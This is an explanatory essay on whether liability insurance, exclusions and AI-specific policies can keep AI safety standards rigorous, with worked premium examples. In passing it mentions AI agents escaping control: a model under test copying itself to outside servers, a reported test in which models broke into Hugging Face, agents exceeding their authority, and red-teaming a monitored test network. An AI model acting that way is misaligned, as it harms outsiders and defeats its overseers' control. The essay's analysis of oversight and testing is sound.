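# Does insurance keep AI safety standards rigorous when risks are opaque, fast-changing or very large?

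## How insurance is meant to make AI companies safer

Insurance is a contract in which a company pays a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer agrees to pay for a specified kind of loss if it occurs. Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes to people it has harmed. The usual purpose of insurance is to spread risk. Many companies pay premiums and a few suffer losses, so no company has to keep enough cash to cover its worst year alone.

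Some lawyers, economists and AI entrepreneurs think insurance could make AI companies safer. An insurer that must pay for the harm an AI system causes has a reason to find out how dangerous the system is, demand precautions and charge careless companies more. Scholars call this "regulation by insurance", in which insurers reduce harm by setting prices and conditions, inspecting policyholders and refusing coverage. The approach depends on how well the insurer assesses the risk.

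### Building a premium

In an invented example, a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as handling customers' refunds with little supervision. An insurer estimates a 2 percent chance that the agent will cause a $10 million claim during the year, which makes the expected loss $200,000. If the insurer sold 100 such policies, it would expect two claims and $20 million in payouts, so charging each company $200,000 would cover only the claims. The insurer therefore adds $40,000 per policy to pay staff, brokers and inspectors. It adds another $30,000 for the chance that the true risk is higher than 2 percent and for the capital it must hold against a bad year. The premium comes to $270,000. The two additions, called the loading, equal 35 percent of the expected loss, and *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes loadings of 30 to 40 percent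 as common.

Now suppose that having a person check every large refund would cost the company $60,000 a year and halve the chance of a claim.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim in the year | 2% | 1% |
| Size of the claim | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expenses (20% of expected loss) | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty (15%) | $30,000 | $15,000 |
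| Premium | $270,000 | $135,000 |

The company spends $60,000 on the check, saves $135,000 on its premium, and becomes safer without anyone ordering it to. But the insurer can offer that saving only if it knows about the check, can tell whether staff carry it out, and knows roughly what it is worth. If the insurer charges $270,000 either way, the premium gives the company no reason to carry out the check.

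The insurer's estimate of the chance of a claim can also be wrong. If the true chance were 4 percent instead of 2 percent, the 100 policies would produce about $40 million in claims against $27 million in premiums. The loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, would be 148 percent instead of the planned 74 percent. The insurer could not identify the mistake from one bad year, because even at a true 2 percent, with independent accidents, four or more claims occur about one year in seven. Insurers of houses and cars can check their estimates against decades of records, which insurers of AI agents do not have.

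Several terms of the contract determine how much of a loss the insurer pays. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from cover. Insurers often pass on part of their own risk by buying reinsurance from other insurers.

### How cover distorts incentives, and how it can correct them

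Before it bought insurance, the company in the example faced the whole $10 million claim. The refund check would have cost $60,000 and cut its expected loss by $100,000, so a sensible manager would have paid for it. Once the company has a policy at a flat price, it no longer has that reason to pay for the check. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. A deductible restores some of the incentive, but often too little. With a $1 million deductible, the check would save the company an expected $10,000 a year, a sixth of what it costs.

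Adverse selection is a different problem, which starts before a policy is signed. Suppose that half the companies seeking cover have a 1 percent chance of a claim and half have a 3 percent chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it prices them all at 2 percent. Some of the safer companies leave because they are overpaying, while the riskier ones stay because they are underpaying, so the insurer's average customer becomes riskier. In a January 2026 piece for LawAI, a legal research institute, Cristian Trout described avoiding this problem as a basic part of underwriting, which is deciding whether to insure someone, on what conditions and at what price.

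Companies' incentives are also distorted without insurance, and this is the best argument for requiring them to buy it. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages a court might order. Suppose a developer has $20 million in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm to other people is $1 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $20,000. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance would reduce the expected harm to others by $500,000 a year but the developer's expected loss by only $10,000, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not adopt it.

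An insurer that had promised to pay the whole $1 billion would weigh the safeguard against the full loss, as the public does, and could offer at least $500,000 off the premium for it. An insurer with a $20 million limit would have no more at stake than the developer had. Larger limits therefore give insurers more reason to reward safeguards, but Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that they also bring more moral hazard. A judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring a liability it would never pay, so Trout argues that the law has to require it to buy cover. He cites research on environmental damage, including a 2019 study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower, as evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy caps their losses and that compulsory cover can help. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that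 arranges insurance for AI agents, and states that it did not fund the research.

### The insurer's tools

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012), by two American law professors, is an influential account of what insurers can do to reduce risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a condensed version. Insurers' most familiar tool is the price they charge. In one of the paper's examples, car insurers often take 20 percent off the premium of owners who fit LoJack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it also protects the neighbours' cars. No single owner would pay for that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street might.

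An insurer can offer a discount for a precaution and leave the choice to the customer, but it can also make the precaution a condition of cover. Some property insurers, for example, set requirements that go beyond the local building code. The insurer can also inspect to check that the customer complies. Insurers of pollution risks send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste, and the engineers tell the operator what to improve if they find problems.

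If a company's answers are bad enough, the insurer can refuse to cover it. Logue (2015) points out in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that refusal is powerful where people need insurance in order to act. Most Americans cannot buy a house without a mortgage or get a mortgage without home insurance, and in most states they cannot legally drive uninsured. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes American insurers as already "regulating by withdrawal", meaning that they exclude AI risks and set no standard that a company could meet to get the cover back. Because these exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, they give companies no reward for being careful.

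The insurer can also refuse to pay. Checking every statement in an application is expensive, so insurers commonly accept the answers and investigate only customers who later file a claim. If the customer lied about something that mattered, the insurer can cancel the policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue regard this as a cheap way to keep all applicants honest. It works best where claims are common. If a company's only serious claim would follow a disaster, a false answer might go undetected for years, and the insurer would investigate only after the harm was done. The victims might then have no insurance to compensate them.

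Safety research is the least obvious tool. American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings, and they have lobbied for airbags. Trout observes that three large insurers can agree to split such costs more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers can. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* sorts liability insurers' activities into seven categories, which cover the tools above as well as handling claims and dealing with public regulators.

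### Does an insurer want fewer losses?

Ben-Shahar and Logue give two reasons why insurance should keep safety standards rigorous. The first is competition. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its price by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. The second is that once a customer has paid, each claim avoided before the policy ends saves the insurer money.

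Neither reason guarantees that insurers as a group want a safer industry. In the refund example, the insurer collected $70,000 above the expected loss when the risk was high and $35,000 when it was low. A single insurer accepts the smaller sum because otherwise a rival will take the customer. Together, insurers would earn more if there were more risk, as long as they priced it properly. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, drawing on work by Avraham and Gilo (2022), argues that insurers therefore have an incentive to cooperate in keeping risk high, for instance by lobbying against new technology. Car insurers campaigned for airbags, so insurers do not always act on this incentive. Still, a regulator who lets insurers collaborate on safety standards should know that they could use the collaboration either to reduce risk or to keep it high.

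Insurance can also increase harm even when no one acts in bad faith. A company may take on a hazardous project that it would have dropped without insurance. Insurers chasing market share may charge too little, which makes dangerous activity cheaper than it should be. An insurer that defends its customer in court gains as much from avoiding liability as from preventing the accident. Critics cite cases in which insurers encouraged policyholders to meet requirements only on paper or to hide information.

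### The dispute among legal scholars

Lawyers debated liability insurance well before anyone proposed it for AI. Abraham, in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, describes tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, as ambivalent about it. A strong argument for insurance is that it makes victims more likely to be paid. The old worry is that defendants have less to fear from the court when their insurer pays.

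Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with the state. Government inspectors see a small sample of what an industry does, their pay does not depend on results, and courts learn only what the parties choose to present. Insurers gather information all the time because they need it to set prices, and they lose money if they get the prices wrong. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that private insurers can do, and in some areas already do, part of the regulator's work, sometimes better than the regulator. They do not say this holds everywhere, and they accept that an insurer's interests will sometimes differ from society's.

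Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this case for insurance is greatly overstated. They agree that insurers fight moral hazard, but argue that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance created. For example, a company without insurance might have a 2 percent chance of an accident. If it buys a policy and nobody supervises it, it becomes less careful and the chance rises to 3 percent. The insurer then inspects the company and adjusts its prices, which lowers the chance to 2.5 percent. The insurer has reduced the risk, but the public is still worse off than if nobody had sold the policy. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control, and they think insurers seldom reduce risk below the level without insurance.

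The two camps disagree partly because they use different baselines. Ben-Shahar and Logue collect examples of insurers making customers more careful, while Abraham and Schwarcz ask how careful those customers would have been without a policy. The second comparison is the right one for designing a compulsory scheme, because the law would be adding insurance where there was none or too little. It is also much harder to make, since it requires knowing how the same companies would have behaved uninsured.

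Trout tries to say when each side is right. If companies were perfectly informed, could pay for all the harm they did and faced courts that worked, they would already take the right amount of care, and an insurer could only make things worse. Insurance can help only when a company is judgment-proof (unable to pay full damages), expects a government rescue, has founders who are too optimistic or is racing its competitors. By this reasoning, insurers have little to add when an AI product gives a customer faulty advice, since customers can take their business elsewhere. They have more to add when a model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits crimes against strangers. The framework is plausible and useful for designing insurance schemes, but it rests mainly on economic theory, and Trout does not estimate the size of the effects. He also notes that no scheme can insure a company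 against harm it does on purpose, and that insurers will not replace the police.

### Fire codes and workers' compensation

Advocates often begin with the history of fire insurance. Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer owned by its policyholders, in 1752, when the city consisted largely of closely packed wooden houses. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the company encouraged building in brick and spread methods of fire prevention. Insurers later paid for Underwriters' Laboratories, which studied the fire hazards of electricity and certified products, and the insurance industry drafted many of the standards that ended up in building codes. This is good evidence that insurers can write technical rules that others adopt. But fire was a relatively easy risk to learn to manage, because houses burned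 often, usually a few at a time, and for much the same reasons from year to year.

Between 1911 and 1921, forty-four American states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for workplace injuries at fixed rates, regardless of fault. Employers who had paid little for accidents now paid a lot, and large firms responded by introducing machine guards, safety departments and hard hats. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (Aldrich 2001) reports that injuries in manufacturing fell about 38 percent, from 24.2 per million hours worked in 1926 to 14.9 in 1939.

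The raw injury rate was 18.6 in 1945, 23 percent below its 1926 level, after the wartime boom had pushed injuries up again. Some accounts give a fall of about half over the same period, but that figure is an estimate from Aldrich's book *Safety First* of the reduction due to safety equipment and practices, after allowing for changes in turnover and working hours. Neither figure alone shows how much insurers contributed, because experienced workers were also changing jobs less, electric motors were replacing dangerous belts and shafts, government scientists were studying explosions, and the compensation laws would have raised the cost of an accident even for an employer with no insurer.

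In Aldrich's account, the new laws had little effect on small companies, which paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident record. The flat premium seems to have removed most of the incentive the laws had just created for them. Ben-Shahar and Logue find some direct evidence that safety improved where insurers adjusted premiums to a firm's own record, especially in larger firms. But many large employers also carried the risk themselves, so part of their improvement came from paying for their own accidents rather than from insurance.

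### The proposal for AI

AIUC's founders set out their version of the argument for AI in a July 2025 essay, *Underwriting Superintelligence*. The company launched publicly the same month with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub. Goldman (2025) covered the launch for Fortune in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* The founders therefore sell the product their argument recommends. They may still be right, but their confidence about what insurers can measure needs support from someone with less to gain.

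The plan combines standards, audits and insurance. A standard sets out what a company must do to keep its AI system safe, and auditors check whether the company does it. The insurer uses the audit result to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Because the insurer pays if the system causes a covered loss, it has a reason to tighten a standard that turns out to be too weak. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with two of AIUC's founders, presents this combination as a way to give businesses confidence in AI agents. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC works with large insurance companies to provide the policies.

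Trout and colleagues argue that insurers want AI to spread, because it opens a new market for them, and want it to be safe, because they pay for the accidents. Trout and colleagues also fear that government rules will be too broad or soon out of date. They give a small-scale example of insurance leading companies to adopt safeguards. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others were making similar promises. Smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could offer the same, and insurers required them to adopt safeguards to get coverage.

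That example supports part of the case. Business customers wanted reassurance, and an outside party with money at risk could provide it, a role that insurers are well placed to fill under Trout's framework. But the risk was a copyright claim, and the pressure came from buyers who could refuse to buy. Nobody can apply that pressure on behalf of the strangers whom a catastrophic accident would hurt, which is why some proposals would make insurance compulsory. One of them, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, favors compulsory insurance over letting developers choose and pay their own certifiers.

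Trout and colleagues, who are among the advocates, concede that there are still no sophisticated risk models for frontier AI (the most capable systems), and that insurers who cannot model a risk cannot effectively reward good behaviour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, provided the whole industry coordinates on matters such as collecting incident data and modelling catastrophes.

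### Four tests of rigour

An insurer's assessment can fail even when everyone involved means well, and the refund example contains the main ways it can do so.

1. **Does it tell companies apart?** If the company with the refund check and the company without it pay the same $270,000, the check is a waste of money for whoever installs it. The small employers in Aldrich's history faced prices of this kind.

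2. **Does it verify its conditions?** The 1 percent estimate assumes that a person really looks at each large refund. A ticked box on an application form costs the company nothing, and earns the same discount if the insurer never visits.

3. **Does it charge enough?** An insurer that assumes 2 percent when the truth is 4 percent makes risky activity look cheap and may run out of money when claims arrive. High prices do not pass the test on their own, because a uniformly high price still fails to separate careful companies from careless ones.

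4. **Does it keep up?** The insurer examined a particular agent on a particular day. If the company replaces the underlying model in March, or lets the agent approve refunds ten times as large, the premium it paid in January belongs to a system that no longer exists.

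## Checking which AI losses are covered at all

The four tests apply only to losses that the insurer has agreed to pay for. If a policy excludes a kind of loss, the insurer has no financial reason to estimate how likely it is or to ask the company to prevent it. So the first thing to check about an insurance regime for AI is which losses the insurer would have to pay for.

### How to read a policy

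Policies define cover in one of two ways. A named-perils policy covers only the causes of loss it lists. A broad policy covers every loss of a general type unless an exclusion removes it. Commercial general liability insurance, which American businesses buy in case they harm outsiders, is broad. It covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

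Some policies written for AI list the events they cover. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to sell one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy centres on a defined "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or exposing data. Judging a policy like this means checking whether the definition includes each accident that matters.

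In a broad policy, the exclusions matter more, and one or two words can decide a claim. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to plan its cleaning rota and a customer slips on a wet floor. The claim is for a fall, but under the "arising out of" wording, the insurer could argue that it arose out of the chatbot's rota. Older exclusions for data loss or professional services can also apply to AI claims without mentioning AI.

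The definitions of ordinary words in a policy need checking too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to CSIS, a review of the incident written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

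National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* works through a case in which an AI note-taker invents an entry in a patient's record and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice and the doctor's professional liability policy should pay. If the software passed the false entry straight into a prescription, coverage is less clear because no professional made the mistake.

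The last thing to look for is a sub-limit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Suppose the company with the refund agent has a $10 million policy with a $500,000 sub-limit for losses caused by AI. If the agent causes a $10 million claim, the insurer pays only $500,000. At a 2 percent chance of a claim, the insurer expects to pay $10,000 a year, and having a person check large refunds would save it $5,000 of that. The check costs $60,000, so the insurer could not offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Although the policy covers AI, the company would bear the other $9.5 million of the claim itself, and that uninsured loss gives it nearly all its reason to be careful.

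### Silent cover

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. If a chatbot gives a customer instructions that flood a kitchen, a general liability policy may pay because it covers property damage and doesn't exclude damage caused by software. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers cover falls under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from autumn 2026 carried by the Hindustan Times. CSIS attributes a very similar figure, for AI agents, to a July report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two may be the same estimate.

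Under silent cover, an insurer may have to pay for AI losses, but neither the premium nor the policy conditions depend on how the customer uses AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. A company that lets an unsupervised agent issue refunds therefore pays the same premium as one that keeps a person in charge. Victims may also have trouble getting compensated. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that silent wording could leave claims in dispute.

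### What insurers are removing

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Its forms underlie about 82 percent of American property and casualty policies, according to a law firm's estimate cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Verisk describes them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

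- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. The flooded kitchen would stay in the policy, but a chatbot's defamatory statement about a competitor would not.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

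None of these forms would affect the refund agent, because its mistakes cost money without injuring anyone or damaging property. Companies usually insure that kind of loss under professional liability (errors and omissions) policies. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written an "absolute" exclusion for those policies and for directors' liability. It removes coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke it even if a plaintiff only alleged that AI played a part. Verisk is also considering optional exclusions for AI agents.

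The Information, a technology news site, reported on April 23, 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. PYMNTS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. CSIS adds AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026. State regulators oversee insurers' solvency and protect consumers, but generally let insurers choose which risks to take, so the approvals do not show that regulators consider AI uninsurable.

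A filing also doesn't mean that the insurer has used the exclusion. AIG told regulators it had no plans to apply its own, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, yet calls the rollout limited. In July, Insurance Journal interviewed an insurance lawyer and a Verisk vice president, and neither knew how many insurers were attaching the forms. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That is a small part of the national market for business policies.

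Buyers are pushing back against AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October to say it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Still, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found in November that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover.

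CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a grid of 14 AI risks against eight types of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 boxes are marked "excluded". This is weaker evidence than it looks. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, adapted the grid from work Aon published in 2023, before the ISO exclusions existed, and its full label is "excluded, unless customised contingent liability added". Many of the boxes would be marked "excluded" for any technology, since an employment policy, for example, isn't meant to pay for a patent dispute. A company also needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss.

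### What the AI policies pay for

A small specialist market covers AI explicitly. PYMNTS reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

| Policy | What it pays for | Highest reported limit | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed target | $50 million | Experts examine the model, and its error rate sets the price |
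| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from a model's errors, invented facts or poor performance, and regulatory violations | $25 million | Armilla assesses the model's quality |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million | An audit against AIUC's standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Within CSIS's range for the market | The buyer is a medium-sized or large company using generative AI |

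In June 2026, CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its existing product lines. Beazley's underwriters now ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that QBE, another large insurer, covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules. QBE's condition is the clearest link between cover and a published standard.

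aiSure comes closest to the first two of the four tests. Munich Re and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. For financial losses of the customer's own, nobody has to sue first. A model with more errors costs more to insure, and Munich Re has measured the errors instead of relying on an application form. But an error rate is a fact about routine work. A mortgage-screening tool that wrongly rejects 2 percent of applicants instead of 1 percent will show it within weeks, whereas a year of good results reveals little about a failure that happens once in a thousand years of use.

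Some AI policies have large gaps of their own. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could rule out cover for most products built on large language models, since Anthropic tells investors that developers cannot fully control what a model does. The generative AI cover that AXA XL added to its cyber policies in 2024 applies mainly to companies that build or run their own models, so a business that only uses ChatGPT may not be covered.

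### How the limits compare with the claims

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. That is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, which it is paying from its own funds. A $50 million specialist policy would equal a thirtieth of that settlement.

The comparison is a little unfair to the specialist insurers, which mostly serve businesses that use AI. A $25 million limit is ample for the company with the refund agent, but the developers can't buy similar cover at the size they need. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and so has an interest in describing a shortage,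 but Anthropic has raised the same concern as a buyer. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning to investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic incident. Both developers have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers they would own.

Customer contracts also limit how much insurers can influence AI developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. Suppose a company pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a defect in the model causes a $10 million loss. The company's insurer pays the claim and, under those terms, can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The insurer can press the company to add human checks, but it has almost no leverage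 over OpenAI, which could fix the defect for every customer.

### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria in 1982 for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in an October 2025 report. An asterisk marks the three criteria where the report found the most serious problems.

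| Criterion | What insurers need | The problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, insurers cannot tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss* | A worst case the insurer could survive | Faulty AI-written code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss* | A moderate typical claim | Fines and misinformation can be very costly, and there are few past claims to go by |
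| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds | Records are short and uses vary, though losses should become frequent enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry* | An insurer that knows roughly what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Extra charges for uncertainty may shut out small firms |
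| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Insuring harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
| Legality | Clear law on what insurers may cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS relies on this assessment but describes it inconsistently. Its fuller account has AI failing three criteria, under strain on five and facing minimal difficulty on one, for a total of nine. Elsewhere, it puts six under strain and lists loss frequency among the failures. Geneva Association (2025), the summary of the report, lists maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the three that stand out, so loss frequency should not be among the failures. The exact count matters little, because the Geneva Association calls its ratings inherently subjective and offers them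 as a basis for discussion.

CSIS illustrates the average-loss problem with losses ranging from the roughly 800 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot misled a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to one kind of failure, a system confidently generating false content. But the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who faked its executives on a video call, and the Anthropic case concerned copyright. No court has awarded the $110 million that a solar company wants from Google over a false AI summary. An insurer that priced chatbot errors, fraud and copyright separately would face a narrower range of losses for each, which helps explain why the specialist policies define their cover so tightly.

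Information asymmetry is harder to address through contract terms. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, those most willing to buy AI cover were heavy users of generative AI and companies that had already suffered serious incidents (Carrier Management, 2025). This pattern is consistent with adverse selection, but heavy users also have more to insure.

The other two failures concern the size of losses, and an insurer can solve both for itself with a policy limit, without making AI any safer. A $50 million limit caps the insurer's loss on a policy whatever the AI does. AI then becomes more insurable by Berliner's criteria, but the developer or its victims still bear any loss above $50 million.

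### Is withdrawal honest underwriting?

An insurer that excludes AI could be seen as rigorous, because it has no loss records and cannot see inside its customers' systems, so any price would be a guess. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI is a "wide-ranging technology" whose claims will probably increase. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, argues that without exclusions some underwriters would refuse the customer altogether. Charging nothing extra for a growing risk also fails the third test, and an exclusion at least ends that underpricing.

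CSIS, by contrast, accuses insurers of regulating AI by withdrawing cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to require testing, documentation and incident plans in return for cover.

The refund check, which costs $60,000 a year, helps to test the two readings.

| The company's position | What the check saves it each year | Worth $60,000? |
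|---|---|---|
| Silent cover at a flat price | $0 | No |
| AI excluded, company has $50 million in assets | $100,000 | Yes |
| AI excluded, company has $1 million in assets | $10,000 | No |
| AI covered at a price that depends on the check | $135,000 | Yes |

In the richer company's case, an exclusion is better than silent cover because the company now pays for its own mistakes. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects this effect. She cites advisers who tell companies to keep people in control of important decisions and list the AI systems they use, in case insurers withdraw cover. But companies may not follow this advice. The exclusion changes almost nothing for the poorer company, while the people it harms lose the insurance that might have compensated them.

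An insurer that stops covering AI losses no longer helps create safety incentives, though some other incentives remain. It also learns more slowly about AI risks, because an insurer that pays no AI claims collects no claims data, and a lack of data was its reason for withdrawing. The Geneva Association advises insurers to start with small trial products instead of waiting for better data.

The honest-underwriting reading is most convincing for losses that nobody can estimate, such as a failure in a model that thousands of companies share, and less so for wording as broad as Berkley's. Hospitals have long insured against wrong dosages and missed diagnoses, and insurers know what those cost. When AI contributes to one, the insurer has to estimate how much the odds have changed, which is difficult but far from a complete guess. If an insurer excludes transcription errors along with catastrophes,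 we learn that it wants to avoid both, but little about whether it could have priced the errors.

In late 2026, insurers more often carry AI risk without assessing it than withdraw from covering it. Most AI risk is still under silent cover, in policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, and exclusions are only starting to spread. CSIS is therefore also premature in describing the market as already regulating by withdrawal.

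### Signs that a regime is strict only about small losses

Even a careful insurer will focus on the losses it would have to pay for. Suppose a developer has a $50 million policy and could adopt either of two safeguards. The first halves a 10 percent yearly chance of a $5 million claim for faulty output, which saves the insurer an expected $250,000 a year. The second halves a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster. This reduces the expected harm to the public by $500,000 a year but saves the insurer only $25,000, because the policy pays at most $50 million. The first safeguard is therefore worth ten times as much to the insurer, although the second prevents twice as much harm. If the policy excluded the disaster, the second would save the insurer nothing.

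Someone reviewing a regime can look for this pattern in the documents.

- The insurer's questions and tests deal with wrong answers, data leaks and offensive output, and none of them deals with an accident larger than the policy limit.
- The limit is a small fraction of the losses the developer describes to its own investors.
- AI losses have a sub-limit, but the company quotes the full limit to customers and regulators.
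- The policy covers a named model doing a named job, so an agent that exceeds its instructions may fall outside it.
- Claims records show many small payments, and the insurer offers them as proof that its safety conditions work against disasters too.

A regulator can also ask the insurer to describe the three worst accidents the developer could cause and how much it would pay for each. If it would pay nothing, or only a few percent of the damage, in all three cases, its approval is evidence only about everyday errors. Developers have a reason to let people treat it as evidence about the worst accidents too. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, and that even a policy worth far less than the possible loss shows that an outsider has assessed the risk.

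## Assessing an AI developer whose risks the insurer cannot see

AI developers train their own models, test them before release and keep the records of what went wrong, so they know far more about the risks than an insurer can learn from an application form. To assess those risks, the insurer has to decide how much of that information to obtain and how much of the developer's account to believe.

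### Five ways to look at a developer

Suppose a developer tests new AI agents on its own network and tells the insurer that monitoring software stops any agent that tries to get out. The insurer could check this claim in five ways, ranging from weak to strong.

The cheapest way for an insurer to assess a developer is a questionnaire. Suppose the insurer asks whether the developer monitors agents during tests, and the developer answers yes. The insurer then knows that the developer has thought about the problem, and it may be able to refuse a later claim if the answer was false. But the developer could honestly answer yes whether its software watches every agent or watches only half of them and sends alerts that nobody reads at weekends.

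A certificate gives the insurer more than the developer's word, because an auditor has compared the developer's practices with a written standard and may have watched the software stop a test agent. But the certificate covers only the standard's requirements and the period the auditor examined, and an auditor whom the developer pays has a reason to be lenient.

With little help from the developer, an insurer can scan the computers that the developer exposes to the internet, and repeat the scan every day. The scan might find a server with an old security flaw, which could help thieves steal a model. The insurer still won't know how the AI agents inside the network behave or whether anyone is watching them.

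Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, examines the risk more directly. Specialists try to make the system fail, for example by leaving a gap in the test network to see whether an agent uses it and whether the monitoring software reacts. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that testers can do this quite cheaply to live AI systems, but not to nuclear power plants. A failure found this way is strong evidence of risk, but a system that passes may still fail in situations the testers didn't think of.

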